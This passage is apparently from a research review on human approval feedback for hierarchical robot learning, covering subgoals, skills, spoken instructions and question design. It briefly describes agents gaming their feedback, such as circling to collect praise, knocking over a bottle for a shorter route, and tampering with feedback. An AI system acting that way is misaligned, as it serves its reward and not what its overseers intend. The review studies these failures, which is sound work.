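Once the controller is reliable, only the four labels and four checks remain. The calculation assumes that every label takes the same effort, that the teacher makes no mistakes, and that the teacher can check a subgoal by looking only at where the agent ended up.

Le and colleagues tested the method in mazes of 16 rooms, where the agent had to reach a target without stepping into lava. The subgoals were to enter the next room to the north, south, east or west, or to go to the target. Each took about five steps, and a route took 10 to 12 subgoals. The teacher was a program that calculated the best route. The agent approached a 100% success rate in new mazes within 1,000 training attempts and needed only a fraction of the command labels that ordinary DAgger required.

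In a second experiment, which is closer to approval of goals, the teacher supplied only subgoals and the controller learned the commands by trial and error. The task was the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must fetch a key and open a door. A person chose four subgoals and drew boxes on the screen to detect when the agent reached them, and a program could then supply all the labels. That person did not need to be able to play the game. In 81 of 100 runs, the agent learned to reach the first three subgoals. In almost half of the runs, it had not learned to reach the fourth, the door, after four million frames. A similar agent without a teacher failed to master even the second subgoal, the key.

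In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues write that human trainers give the feedback in this method. But in the experiments, people only designed the subgoals and their detectors. The results therefore show how much labelling goals can save if the labels are right, but not how often a person would label them correctly.

*Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (Watkins, Darrell and colleagues, 2021) compared advice about locations with advice about individual movements. A coach either gave the agent a direction at every step or named a waypoint, a location on the way to the target. The agent had already learned to follow this advice in simpler tasks. A second policy then used the coached attempts to learn to do the task without advice. In the following results, the coach was a program, and the agents in each row had reached the same point in training.

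| Task | Direction at every step | Waypoint as map coordinates | Waypoint relative to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a point through a 10×10 maze | 69% | 62% | 85% |
| Moving a point through a 13×13 maze | 16% | 22% | 45% |
| Walking an ant through a 3×3 maze | 25% | 77% | 80% |
| Walking an ant through a 6×6 maze | 4% | 56% | 55% |

Both kinds of waypoint specify the same place, but the point learned better when the coach gave the location relative to the point's current position. A human coach does not need to notice the difference, because the interface can convert a click on a map into either form.

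Watkins and colleagues also used BabyAI, a simple grid world with rooms, doors and objects. Waypoints led to higher average success than action-by-action advice in all seven test tasks. Mean success was about 36% compared with 26%, although the results overlapped in several tasks.

These comparisons count each piece of advice as one unit, regardless of how much effort it takes the coach to give. Watkins and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong simplification and ran a small experiment with human coaches, all of them Berkeley researchers. In BabyAI, 30 minutes of clicking on waypoints led to slightly lower average success than 30 minutes of demonstrating with the arrow keys. Demonstration was not possible with the ant, but 30 minutes of waypoints produced an agent comparable to one that had received 3,000 more units of scripted feedback. The samples were tiny, with three per condition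 in BabyAI and two with the ant.

Waypoints have little to improve on in the grid task because arrow keys already suit a person who is steering an agent around a grid. They can help more with the ant, whose joints nobody can steer by hand, and a robot arm is more like the ant. But a coach has to think of a good waypoint, whereas a supervisor who gives approval only has to judge one that the agent proposes.

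Delaying advice may also do less harm when the advice is about locations rather than commands. In the maze tasks, agents did at least as well when the scripted coach added waypoints after an attempt as when it gave them during the attempt, but in BabyAI they did worse with the delayed waypoints. Laskey's students had great difficulty choosing robot commands after the fact, but nobody has shown that they would have found waypoints easier.

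The savings also depend on how well the agent follows the advice. The ant made little progress when it tried to learn by trial and error to follow waypoints given as map coordinates. It learned to follow them with the help of advice it could already follow, waypoints relative to its own position. In the largest ant maze, no form of advice led to any success. In the two smaller mazes, the advised agents levelled off, and an agent without advice eventually did better, performing nearly perfectly after a million units of ordinary reward.

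### Goals that the controller fails to reach

A supervisor may approve a location that the controller can't reach. In HIRO, such a goal usually leads to less task reward, so the high-level policy learns to avoid it. If the supervisor scores each goal before the arm moves, the policy loses this correction. The arm could spend five seconds pushing against an obstacle, and the high-level policy would still propose the same location again because the supervisor scored it highly.

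In *MENTOR*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2024) expected human preferences to cause this problem. An annotator in their system compares two subgoals, and a model learns to give higher scores to the preferred ones. People might well prefer subgoals close to the final goal, and the high-level policy would then soon propose the final goal itself, before the controller could reach it.

MENTOR therefore subtracts a penalty from the score of any subgoal that is too far away. The high-level policy maximizes

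Σ [score(s_i, g_i) − α · max(d_i − k, 0)],

where d_i is the estimated distance to subgoal g_i, k is the current limit and α is the weight of the penalty. The distance is an estimate of how many steps the journey will take, because a place just behind a wall may be close in centimetres but far away for the robot. A subgoal that the controller failed to reach counts as being at the maximum distance. The system regularly tests the controller, raises k if it usually succeeds and lowers k if it often fails. It also increases α when the subgoals exceed the limit and reduces it when they do not.

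Zhou and colleagues tested MENTOR on six simulated tasks, including pushing and lifting objects with a robot arm. MENTOR learned faster than the four methods they compared it with. In the tasks where they examined the distance limit, the controller learned more slowly without the limit. On one pushing task, 1,000 attempts took 18.6 minutes of computing time with MENTOR and 10.8 minutes with a simpler method, but MENTOR needed less than a third as much training to reach a good policy. Scripts supplied most of the preferences, so these results are better evidence for the distance limit than for the quality of human judgement.

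Zhou and colleagues' method also differs from approval in two ways. First, their high-level policy maximizes the sum of its scores, so it is not myopic. Since the scores are never negative, the policy could in principle gain by choosing extra subgoals, much like the agents that went in circles to collect praise. Second, the two subgoals in a comparison may come from different situations, so the annotator may have to decide whether moving to the tray in one scene is better than moving to a cup in another. Approval only requires ranking the options in a single scene.

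The arm can also fail when the goal is reachable. Suppose the supervisor approves the tray, but the hand stops three centimetres short and drops the cup on the rim. A supervisor who gives a single score for the whole attempt may mark it down, and the high-level policy will learn that the tray was a bad choice. Le and colleagues avoid this by asking about the subgoal and its execution separately. If the robot can measure the position of its hand, a person may not be needed to judge the execution.

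A distance reward does little to prevent such near misses. A cup that lands three centimetres from the tray still gives the controller a reward of −3, close to the best possible value. MENTOR instead rewards its controller only for coming within a set distance of the subgoal. A near miss then counts as a failure, but a controller that rarely succeeds has little to learn from. MENTOR compensates by treating a failed attempt as a successful attempt to reach wherever the robot ended up.

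### A good goal reached by a bad route

Suppose the cup is 40 cm from the tray and a glass bottle stands in between. The supervisor approves the tray as the goal and assumes that the arm will go round the bottle. Moving straight to the tray at 20 cm a second takes 100 commands and gives the controller a total reward of about −2,000, ignoring the discount. A detour that goes 10 cm to the side, passes the bottle and comes back takes 150 commands and gives about −3,460. If the hand can knock the bottle over without slowing down, training will favour the straight route, even though it breaks the bottle.

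The supervisor's approval does not affect this result, because the controller never receives it. Approving a location does not specify the hand's path, how tightly it grips the cup, or what else it disturbs. A supervisor who sees the broken bottle might reject the tray next time, even though the tray was the right place for the cup.

Le and colleagues had to rule out a shortcut of this kind in *Montezuma's Revenge*, so they gave the agent only one life per attempt. After picking up the key, the agent has to get back past the obstacles. With more lives, it could have let its character die and restarted at the beginning of the room, with much less of the task left.

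In one of HIRO's tasks, a bad route makes the goal unreachable. The ant starts at (0, 0), its target is at (0, 19) and a movable block stands at (0, 8). If the ant walks straight towards the target, it pushes the block ahead until the block closes the passage. A supervisor who looked only at locations would have every reason to approve the target, even though the direct route leaves the ant stuck. Uesato and colleagues add that a single high-level action could start a long sequence of commands that tampers with the feedback.

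### Controlling the route

The designer can limit the controller, such as by setting a maximum speed and grip force or an area around the bottle that the hand must not enter. The designer can also subtract a penalty from the distance reward. In the bottle example, the collision penalty would have to exceed 1,460 to make the detour the better route. The designer could adjust the penalty during training, as MENTOR adjusts α, but would still need to know that collisions with bottles matter.

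These limits need no extra judgements from the supervisor, but someone has to foresee the harmful side effects and describe them to a program, which is the work that human feedback was supposed to avoid. Strict limits also make more locations unreachable. If the hand must stay 20 cm away from glass, it may be unable to pick up a cup next to a glass bottle.

A route preview lets the supervisor see the planned path before the arm moves. The score then applies to the location and the path together, so the supervisor can approve the tray as the location but reject a straight path to it. If this doubles the time per judgement from five seconds to ten, a hundred attempts take the supervisor 67 minutes instead of 33. The preview is useful only if it is accurate and the arm follows it, so the controller also needs a reward for staying on the path. The preview would still not show how hard the hand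 will squeeze the cup.

The high-level policy can also propose intermediate goals. For the bottle, it might first choose a location to one side and then the tray. Le and colleagues suggest the same approach for the door in *Montezuma's Revenge*, which was hard to learn to reach because it was far from the previous subgoal. Splitting each of the robot arm's goals in two increases the supervisor's judgements per attempt from four to eight.

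Intermediate goals can also be harder to judge. To clear the block in HIRO's task, the ant could go to (−8, 0), then to (−8, 8), then push the block aside by moving to (0, 8), and finally head for the target. The first location is 20.6 units from the target, while the starting point is only 19 units away. A supervisor who prefers whatever looks closer to the target would therefore reject the correct first move. Zhou and colleagues propose using distance to the final goal to assess preferences between subgoals, and a script that followed this rule would also reject that move. HIRO learned to go round the block because its high-level policy accounted for later rewards, but a myopic policy depends on the supervisor to see why the ant should first move away.

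## Skills and spoken instructions as actions

A goal location specifies where the hand should end up and leaves the route to the controller, but a skill can specify the route too. For example, a robot arm might have one skill for carrying a cup upright and another for sliding it across the table. Both end with the cup on the tray, but the supervisor can approve of the first and reject the second.

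### A menu of skills

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) gave the standard definition of such a skill, which they called an option. An option has a start condition, which is the set of states in which the agent may choose it. Its internal policy sends the commands while it runs, and its stopping condition gives the probability that it ends in each state it reaches. A single motor command is an option that always stops after one step.

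If an option runs for k steps and ends in state s′, its value is the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1)·r_(k−1) + γ^k·V(s′).

With approval feedback, the supervisor replaces this sum with one score, δ(s, o), for option o in state s. Suppose the gripper is empty, one cup is near the edge of the table, and another is in the middle. The designer has given the arm five skills.

| Skill | May start when | Stops when | Score now |
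|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the cup nearest the edge | the gripper is empty | the gripper holds the cup, or after 5 seconds | 0.9 |
| Pick up the cup nearest the hand | the gripper is empty | the gripper holds the cup, or after 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| Slide the nearest cup to the tray | the gripper is empty | the cup touches the tray, or after 8 seconds | 0.2 |
| Carry the held cup upright to the tray | the gripper holds a cup | the cup stands on the tray | not available |
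| Wait | always | after 1 second | 0.1 |

Because of the start conditions, the supervisor doesn't have to rate actions that make no sense in the current state. The time limits let the supervisor approve of a pick-up without worrying that the arm will keep reaching for a missed cup indefinitely. If the designer freezes the internal policies, the supervisor can learn what each skill does by watching it a few times.

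However, someone has to build the skills, and the agent can only do what those skills allow. If a fork appears on the table, this arm has no skill for it.

### Preferences between skills

A robot can also learn its skills from recordings. *Skill Preferences* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2021) used 601 expert recordings of a simulated kitchen arm and 601 recordings of random movement. A teacher labelled 120 of them as purposeful or random, and a classifier extended these labels to the rest. A network then learned skills of 10 commands each, giving more weight to recordings classified as purposeful. Without the labels, the agent solved none of the six test tasks, such as opening a microwave and then moving a kettle.

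In a second phase, the teacher compared pairs of skill sequences and the agent learned which skills to use. Most tasks took 300 to 1,000 comparisons. On five of the six tasks, the agent eventually did as well as one that had clean expert recordings and the true reward. It also outperformed an agent that learned from preferences over individual commands.

The teacher was a program that preferred whichever sequence made more progress towards finishing the task. It could measure progress equally well in either action space, so the result shows that skills helped the agent learn, but not that they would help a person judge the sequences. A person would also have to watch every sequence, because these skills are unnamed latent vectors.

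Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL*, trained a high-level policy directly on comparisons between sequences of subgoals. Their system, DIPPER, also discourages subgoals that the controller can't yet reach. The high-level policy maximizes the sum of

r + λ[V_L(s, g) − V*_L(s, g)],

plus a bonus for varied choices. Here r is the reward implied by the comparisons, V_L is the controller's expected return for subgoal g, V*_L is the return of the best possible controller, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The bracket is negative when the controller falls short of what is possible. A place that no controller could reach would get little or no penalty, because both values would be low, so the comparisons themselves have to discourage it. Singh and colleagues found that a large λ made the policy propose trivial subgoals.

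DIPPER did better than the systems it was compared with on three simulated manipulation tasks, but three of those systems did better than DIPPER in an easier maze. One of the three used hand-designed skills. It needed only a "reach" skill in the maze, but failed on the harder tasks, where it used skills such as "open gripper" and "close gripper".

Each task took about 10,000 comparisons, which a program computed from the task reward. A person spending five seconds on each would need nearly 14 hours per task, and comparing two long attempts would probably take longer than that. Singh and colleagues argue that such labels stay valid while the controller improves. But the program scored the states that the controller had reached, so a good sequence of subgoals could lose a comparison because the controller could not yet follow it well.

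### Sentences as actions

*Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang et al., 2019) replaces goals and skills with sentences. A high-level policy issues an instruction, and a controller trained to follow instructions carries it out. The sentences come from templates, which keeps the action space small and regular.

*Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues, 2023) used people's own words instead. The researchers recruited pairs of people to solve tasks in a three-dimensional simulated world. One person gave instructions in a chat window and the other controlled the character. A low-level controller learned to imitate the second person's movements, given the instructions, and the researchers then froze it. The high-level policy learned partly by imitating the first person's instructions and partly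 from task reward, and issued a new sentence every eight steps.

The character had to find an apple behind a gate that opened when it placed an object of the right colour on a sensor. In the harder versions, it first had to find out which colour it needed, then choose among several objects. An agent without the high-level policy, given the same data, learned only the easier versions. With imitation alone or reward alone, the two-level agent learned none of the tasks in the time available. A designer who replaced the task reward with approval would therefore probably still need examples of human instructions, because the agent would otherwise have to search an enormous space of sentences for something worth rating.

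People could understand the successful agent's instructions. Ahuja and colleagues attribute this to the frozen controller, which could follow only instructions similar to the ones people had given it, so the policy and controller could not develop a private code. The policy used "Drop it" more often in the harder tasks, possibly to correct the controller's mistakes. A supervisor who had not noticed that the character was carrying the wrong object might reject that instruction.

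A frozen controller may still respond to an instruction in ways that don't match the ordinary meaning of the words. If "move back" made the controller release the wrong object, a policy trained on task reward could learn to issue "move back" to release that object. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) deliberately searches for wordings that make a frozen robot model behave as desired. Approval could counteract this drift from ordinary meaning, because a supervisor who rated "move back" before the character moved would see no reason for it.

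### Correcting short phrases

*RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence about human feedback on actions expressed in words. Its robot model first turns the task and a camera image into a short phrase, such as "move arm forward", and then turns the phrase, task and image into a command. The model learned from 100,000 demonstrations. A program generated the phrases from the robot's recorded movements because human labellers had been inconsistent. They often mislabelled when one movement ended and the next began, and camera angles led them to misjudge the direction of motion.

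RT-H succeeded in 40% of trials on eight difficult tasks, such as opening a jar and pulling a napkin from a dispenser. RT-2, an earlier model that produces commands without phrases, succeeded in 25%. Belkhale and colleagues then collected 30 corrected episodes per task for each model. An operator corrected RT-H by typing a different phrase or pressing a shortcut key, and corrected RT-2 by taking over the arm with a virtual-reality controller.

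| Model and training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| RT-H, trained on corrected phrases | 40% | 63% |
| RT-H, trained on corrected phrases and the resulting commands | 40% | about 49% |
| RT-2, trained on corrected commands | 25% | 13% |

The corrected phrases probably helped because the model could already carry them out and only had to learn when to use them. Manual control may have introduced movements unlike anything in RT-2's training data. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the two models started from different levels and made different mistakes. Each method also got only one round of corrections, and there were just 10 trials per task.

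When operators could correct phrases during the test, RT-H succeeded in nearly every trial. This suggests that people can choose good phrases when they see the effect immediately, which Laskey's students could not do when they corrected recordings. But the arm could still overshoot the bowl after an operator asked for "move arm left", and repeated attempts to fix this could take longer than steering the arm by hand.

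RT-H chooses a new phrase for every command, so a supervisor could easily read its actions, but each would be too brief to tell apart from the next. The operators avoided this problem because each correction stayed in force until they changed it. Asking supervisors to approve phrases would require a similar rule, such as holding each phrase for a second or until the arm reaches an object.

Belkhale and colleagues also describe a trade-off in choosing phrases. "Move arm forward slowly" gives the controller more guidance than "move arm forward", but is harder for the model to predict. "Grasp the handle" would refer to the object rather than the movement, but the program that labels the recordings would then have to recognise handles.

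### Robots that state a subtask before acting

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Several recent ones generate a subtask in words before they generate movements. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes one, built on π0.5, that predicts the next subtask as text and then uses that text instead of the overall instruction to generate movements. In *Actions as Language* (2025), the model writes a subtask, then a motion plan, then the commands, all as text. A supervisor could judge the subtask and the motion plan, but a list of joint or hand movements doesn't become easier to judge when a language model writes it.

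*CycleVLA* (2026) adds a check about 90% of the way through each subtask. A vision-language model uses two camera views to predict whether the subtask will succeed. The robot goes back only if there is strong evidence that the subtask will fail. A human supervisor could intervene at the same points.

*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a sentence from a person can improve a robot model without retraining it. After watching the robot fail, the person writes something like "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts this into a direction, a size and a time window, and the system adds this adjustment to the robot's commands.

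After researchers moved the base of a real robot arm, a one-sentence correction for each run of 10 trials raised its success at picking up and placing a familiar object from 10 to 30 out of 30, in each of two conditions. With a new object, success rose from 2 to 24 out of 30. Each sentence took 40 to 80 seconds to write. The robot failed every trial of folding a shirt and stacking boxes, with or without a correction, because it abandoned its plan after at most one step.

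In simulation, the corrections rescued 65 of 139 failed attempts at familiar tasks and 33 of 328 at unfamiliar ones. Kwon and colleagues did not compare this with retrying without a correction, so some of the rescued attempts might have succeeded anyway. Corrections could also make the robot fail when it would otherwise have succeeded. When they applied a correction to all 50 attempts at putting a mug in a microwave, it rescued 5 of 9 failures but spoiled 8 of 41 successes. The researchers wrote all the sentences, so the experiment does not show how well ordinary users would do.

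In that system, a separate program interprets the person's sentence. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the robot model has to interpret a correction itself. The researchers reran a simulated robot arm's failed attempts in three ways: with a different random seed, with a correction added to the instruction, and with the opposite correction. Another AI model wrote the corrections. The researchers checked 50 of them by hand and found that 44 fitted the failure.

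Three general-purpose models succeeded in 12.8% of reruns when given the correction and in 11.8% when given its opposite. They succeeded in 28.2% of plain retries, but those used a new seed, while the corrected attempts kept the seed that had already led to failure. The small difference between the correction and its opposite is therefore stronger evidence that the models made little use of what the words meant.

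Park and colleagues suspected the training data, in which one instruction usually covers a whole demonstration. They retrained five models with a separate sentence for each part of a demonstration. The share of cases in which the arm moved further in the stated direction than it did under the opposite correction rose from about 53% to about 84%, against 50% by chance. This fits the results of RT-H, which also learned from phrases tied to particular movements.

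### One instruction, two controllers

A supervisor approves an instruction based on what they think it means, but the controller may do something else. When Kwon and colleagues asked a robot for "the middle bowl", meaning the middle one in a row on the table, it took the bowl in the middle of the camera image. About half of the failed instructions in their study involved misunderstandings of this kind.

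Suppose the high-level policy proposes "clear the table", and everything on the tray will then go into the sink. Controller A learned by imitating waiters, while controller B learned from a reward for each object it removed from the table.

| What is on the table | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Two cups | puts both cups on the tray | puts both cups on the tray |
| Two cups and a phone | puts the cups on the tray and leaves the phone | puts the cups and the phone on the tray |

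Say that clearing the cups is worth 2 units, clearing the cups but ruining the phone is worth −10, and waiting is worth 0. The supervisor is 95% sure that the arm will leave the phone alone, so they expect the instruction to be worth

0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × (−10) = 1.4.

They therefore prefer it to waiting. If the arm has controller A, the instruction is worth 2 and they are right. If it has controller B, it is worth −10. More generally, the supervisor and the controller each attach probabilities to the possible behaviours b:

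expected by the supervisor: Σ P(b | supervisor's reading) × v(b)

actual: Σ P(b | controller) × v(b)

The supervisor may judge the worth v(b) of every behaviour correctly and still rank the instructions wrongly.

If the supervisor waits to see what happens before giving a score, the high-level policy can learn that "clear the table" is a bad instruction for controller B when there is a phone on the table, but only after the controller has put the phone in the sink. The policy may also learn to avoid the instruction when there are only cups on the table, even though it works well then.

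"Put the two cups on the tray" would avoid this misunderstanding, but the supervisor would have to think of the phone first. Current robot models may also cope badly with extra detail. When Park and colleagues had a language model keep adding instructions for the next part of a task, the general-purpose models' average success rate fell from 69.4% to 56.5%. Retraining with more detailed instructions reduced the average drop to 2 percentage points, and three of the five retrained models did slightly better with the extra instructions.

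### Testing whether words match behaviour

A designer can test whether supervisors' expectations match what the controller does by asking them to predict the result of an instruction. They might state which objects will be on the tray, whether any will be damaged and where the robot's hand will stop. The controller then carries out the instruction in simulation, and the designer counts how often the predictions were right.

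Controllers A and B behave identically when there are only cups, so the designer can't distinguish them with any number of such scenes. If 5% of scenes contain something like a phone, there is a 36% chance (0.95^20) that 20 random scenes will include no such scene. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the designer needs 59 random scenes. The designer would find the difference much sooner by choosing scenes where plausible readings of the sentence lead to different behavior.

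Comparing opposite corrections, as Park and colleagues do, is another useful way to test whether changing the words changes the movement. They also built scenes in which the robot can succeed reliably only by using the instruction. In one, it has to grasp a carrot by a particular end, and in another it has to avoid an invisible barrier by approaching from the stated side. Even the retrained models chose the correct end no more often than chance, and every successful approach to the carrot passed over the barrier. The models' training sentences had mostly described directions of movement and seldom mentioned parts of objects, so passing the first test did not mean that they could follow other kinds of instruction.

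When subgoals are locations, a program can measure how closely the controller follows the high-level policy. Singh and colleagues calculate the average distance between the proposed subgoals and the places the controller reaches. Sentences have no equally simple measure, and accurate movements don't guarantee a match. *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) argues that a robot's representation of actions should also preserve the distinctions that language makes. For example, "place the cup" and "drop the cup" may involve almost the same path and differ only in the last few centimetres.

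The robot can also check whether its movements will match the stated plan before it acts. *Do What You Say* (2025) generates several possible movement sequences for a plan and uses a vision-language model to select the one whose outcome fits best. This helps when the controller only sometimes behaves as the supervisor expects. It would not help if the vision-language model also interpreted "clear the table" to include the phone.

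### Four kinds of action compared

The scores below are rough judgements and assume the supervisor is not a robotics expert. Distinctness is how much the available actions usually differ in value, and predictability is how well the supervisor can predict what an action will do. The scores for skills assume that each skill has a name and a fixed internal policy.

| Action type | Readability | Distinctness | Predictability of effect | Range of behaviour |
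|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuator commands | Low: a list of torques means little to most people | Low: most commands barely change the outcome | Low: the supervisor must foresee the commands that follow | High: anything the hardware can do |
| Goal locations | High if the interface shows them on an image | Medium: distant locations differ clearly, neighbouring ones do not | Medium: the end point is clear but the route is not | Medium: any reachable position, but not the speed, grip or manner of movement |
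| Skills | High if the supervisor has seen them run | High if the designer keeps the menu short and varied | High in familiar scenes, lower in new ones | Low: only what the menu contains |
| Sentences | High | Medium: different tasks are easy to tell apart, paraphrases and very brief movements are not | Low to medium: it depends on the match between words and behaviour | High in principle, but only as wide as the controller's training in practice |

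## Asking the supervisor the right question

An agent can ask a supervisor about an action such as "put the cup on the shelf" in several ways. The supervisor might score it from 1 to 5, label it good or bad, compare it with "put the cup in the sink", or suggest something better. These questions differ in how much effort they take to answer and in what the agent can learn from the answer.

### Scores, labels, comparisons and corrections

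*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) reviews 141 papers and classifies feedback along nine dimensions. Some of these describe what the person does, such as judging an action or saying what the agent should have done. Others describe whether the feedback is about one action or several, a single moment or a whole attempt, and behaviour the person has watched or has to imagine.

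They also name seven qualities of good feedback. It should be easy to give and expressive enough to convey what the person means. The system that collects it should record how sure the person was, and the meaning of an answer should depend as little as possible on the circumstances. The learning algorithm needs answers that are informative, unbiased and precise. An answer is precise if the person would give the same one again.

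| Form | What the supervisor has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Place one action on a scale and use the scale the same way every time | The meaning of a 4 can drift during a session |
| Good or bad | Decide whether one action is acceptable | Two good actions get the same label |
| Comparison | Look at two actions and pick the better one | The answer doesn't show whether both are bad |
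| Correction | Think of a better action and express it | It takes skill, and many different answers are possible |
| "Not sure" | Notice that they can't tell | The agent learns little or nothing about the action |

Metz and colleagues expect comparisons of observed behaviour to be the most consistent form of feedback. They expect corrections to be less consistent, because the person has to imagine an alternative, and demonstrations from scratch to vary even more. Scores also have known biases, since people tend to give more positive than negative ratings and their earlier judgements influence later ones. A designer can measure consistency by asking some questions twice.

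*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) also found that people's comparisons were more consistent than their scores, especially when they judged simulated robots. Even when a program supplied perfect answers instead of people, agents in the robot tasks learned much better from comparisons than from exact scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In Atari games, neither was consistently better.

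Comparisons closely fit the definition of approval, which requires only that the supervisor can order the actions available in a state. If the robot arm has five skills, four reliable comparisons are enough to find the best one. Comparing all ten pairs takes longer but can reveal contradictions. The training algorithm still needs numbers, so it must find scores whose differences predict the supervisor's choices.

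If a cup belongs in the dishwasher, a supervisor who has to choose between the shelf and the sink will pick one of them, and the agent will learn to prefer that choice. A "neither" button would prevent this, and a correction would also show the agent where the cup belongs. But the agent can use that correction only if it has an action for putting cups in the dishwasher.

### Judging an action or a state

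Supervisors should also know whether they are judging the agent's choice or its situation. Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020) asked for these judgements separately in *FRESH*. A person reviewed recordings of an agent playing an Atari game and labelled its actions as good or bad. The person could also label states by how promising they were for earning reward. The action label was meant to be independent of how good the state was.

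In the example of the racing car on the muddy road, a supervisor with only one pair of buttons might press "bad" because the car should not be there. This would teach the agent that its sensible steering was wrong.

A myopic agent can't use a label for its current state to choose between actions, because the label is the same for all of them. A label for the state an action leads to is more useful, provided the agent can predict that state. When actions are specified as goal locations, judging an action is almost the same as judging the state it leads to. "Cup on the tray" describes both the action and the state it should produce, so the supervisor can judge the action by picturing the result, although this doesn't take into account the route the agent follows.

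Xiao and colleagues assume that each state has exactly one best action. A "good" label then identifies that action, while a "bad" label only rules one out. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. If five actions are equally likely to be the best, "good" provides log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits and "bad" provides log₂ (5/4) ≈ 0.3 bits. With a thousand actions, "bad" provides only 0.0014 bits. An untrained agent mostly receives "bad" labels, so good-or-bad questions work much better when it has few actions to choose from. The assumption of a single best action can be wrong, for example when it makes no difference which of two cups the arm picks up first.

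Reviewers could also answer "not sure" or skip the rest of a recording, which saved them time but taught the agent nothing. The trained agent scored about 180 in Bowling, compared with about 150 for a human expert, and matched an expert in Skiing. Unlike Deep TAMER's agents, it also learned from the game's own score, so the results don't show how well it would have played with human labels alone.

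### Learning preferences about interface designs

When Uesato and colleagues suggest that approval could benefit from preference elicitation, they cite Gajos and Weld (2005), in *Preference Elicitation for Interface Optimization*. That work is about computer interfaces. A program called SUPPLE designs control panels automatically and has to decide, for example, whether people should set the brightness of a lamp with a slider or a drop-down list. It chooses the design o with the lowest cost:

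cost(o) = Σ u_k · f_k(o).

Here f_k(o) records whether, or how strongly, the design has property k, and u_k is the weight of that property. SUPPLE had more than 40 weights, which its developers had to set by hand. Gajos and Weld built a second program, ARNAULD, to learn the weights from people's preferences between actual designs, because people can say which of two designs they prefer but have difficulty quantifying that preference.

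ARNAULD can learn by showing someone two designs and asking which they prefer, if either, or by observing the changes people make themselves. If someone right-clicks on the volume control and replaces a list with a slider, ARNAULD records a preference for the slider without having to ask. Each preference becomes an inequality requiring the cost function to rate the rejected design at least as high as the preferred one. ARNAULD then looks for weights that satisfy these inequalities by as wide a margin as possible, but tolerates some violations because people contradict themselves.

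A small change can affect the whole panel. Sliders might take up so much space that SUPPLE has to split the panel into tabs. ARNAULD then asks a second question, about the complete designs. The first answer shows which control the person prefers if everything else stays the same, and the second shows whether they still prefer it given its effect on the rest of the panel. Approval feedback requires the second kind of judgement. The shelf may be a better place for a cup than the sink, but not if the cup takes the last space the plates need.

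ARNAULD chooses its questions carefully because comparing nearly identical designs provides little information, and people may be unable to compare very different ones. Gajos and Weld tried two methods. The first picks a question that would rule out about half of the remaining possible weights. The second looks for parts of a panel where, under the current weights, an unused alternative scores almost as well as the control SUPPLE chose, or better. In simulations, both methods led to nearly ideal panels after about 25 questions, and random questions took much longer. When the simulated user gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, the second method still needed about 25 questions. The first did noticeably worse because it spread its questions evenly and was slow to return to weights that a wrong answer had distorted.

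Gajos and Weld also ran an informal study with two SUPPLE developers and two experienced programmers who barely knew the system. All four produced good weights with ARNAULD in 10 to 15 minutes, while the developers had needed 20 to 40 minutes by hand. All four also considered ARNAULD easier and more accurate. But the developers set the weights by hand first, so they had already thought about the problem when they used ARNAULD.

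The developers' answers contradicted their own hand-set weights 26% and 22% of the time. Gajos and Weld conclude that weights are hard to set by hand, though some of the answers may have been wrong instead. Fewer than 10% of all answers to ARNAULD's questions were undecided, but some participants had trouble finding all the differences between complex designs. Two wanted to combine the methods more closely, for example by editing the designs ARNAULD showed them.

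*Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization* criticises most elicitation methods for asking people to predict how much they would like an interface they have not used. A supervisor who approves a robot's action before the robot carries it out has to make the same kind of prediction, and the action is harder to judge than an interface, whose whole design is visible on the screen.

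### How much behaviour to show

Christiano and colleagues showed people two video clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. People could also say the clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. The average comparison took three to five seconds. They trained a reward model to predict the answers, then trained the agent on its predictions. With 700 human comparisons per task, agents did nearly as well on several simulated robot tasks as agents trained on the true reward.

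Christiano and colleagues found that comparing longer clips was more useful per comparison than comparing shorter ones, but provided less information per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip. Beyond a certain length, the time they took was roughly proportional to the length of the clip. The researchers therefore tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true. Shortening the clips further saved little time, and the extra time needed for longer clips would have been better spent on more comparisons.

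In the robot tasks, agents trained on comparisons of single frames did much worse than agents trained on the same number of comparisons of clips. A program made these comparisons and could evaluate a single frame without difficulty, so clips must have some advantage besides being easier for people to judge. Human judges also benefited from the context in longer clips of Atari games. In Q*bert, the agent failed to complete the first level with human feedback, perhaps because even clips of one to two seconds were confusing.

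Some things that matter can't be seen in a clip. The standard versions of the robot tasks include a penalty for large torques, and Christiano and colleagues removed it because a person watching a video can't see torques. However long the clips were, a supervisor could not have taught the agent to avoid large torques.

Researchers still have no theory of how long clips should be. *SP3O (2026)* notes that nobody has justified using short clips instead of complete attempts, or examined that choice theoretically. The results for clips also do not apply directly to approval, because the two clips in a comparison usually start from different situations and the model treats the answer as a judgement of the rewards within each clip.

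### Choosing questions that people can answer

Suppose a robot wants to know how fast to move and considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres a second equally likely to be right. It could try to eliminate half of the possibilities by asking whether the supervisor prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres a second. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use this example to show that a question can look ideal to the robot when a person can't answer it. They recommend choosing the question with the highest information gain:

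information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | hypothesis), where H = −Σ p · log₂ p.

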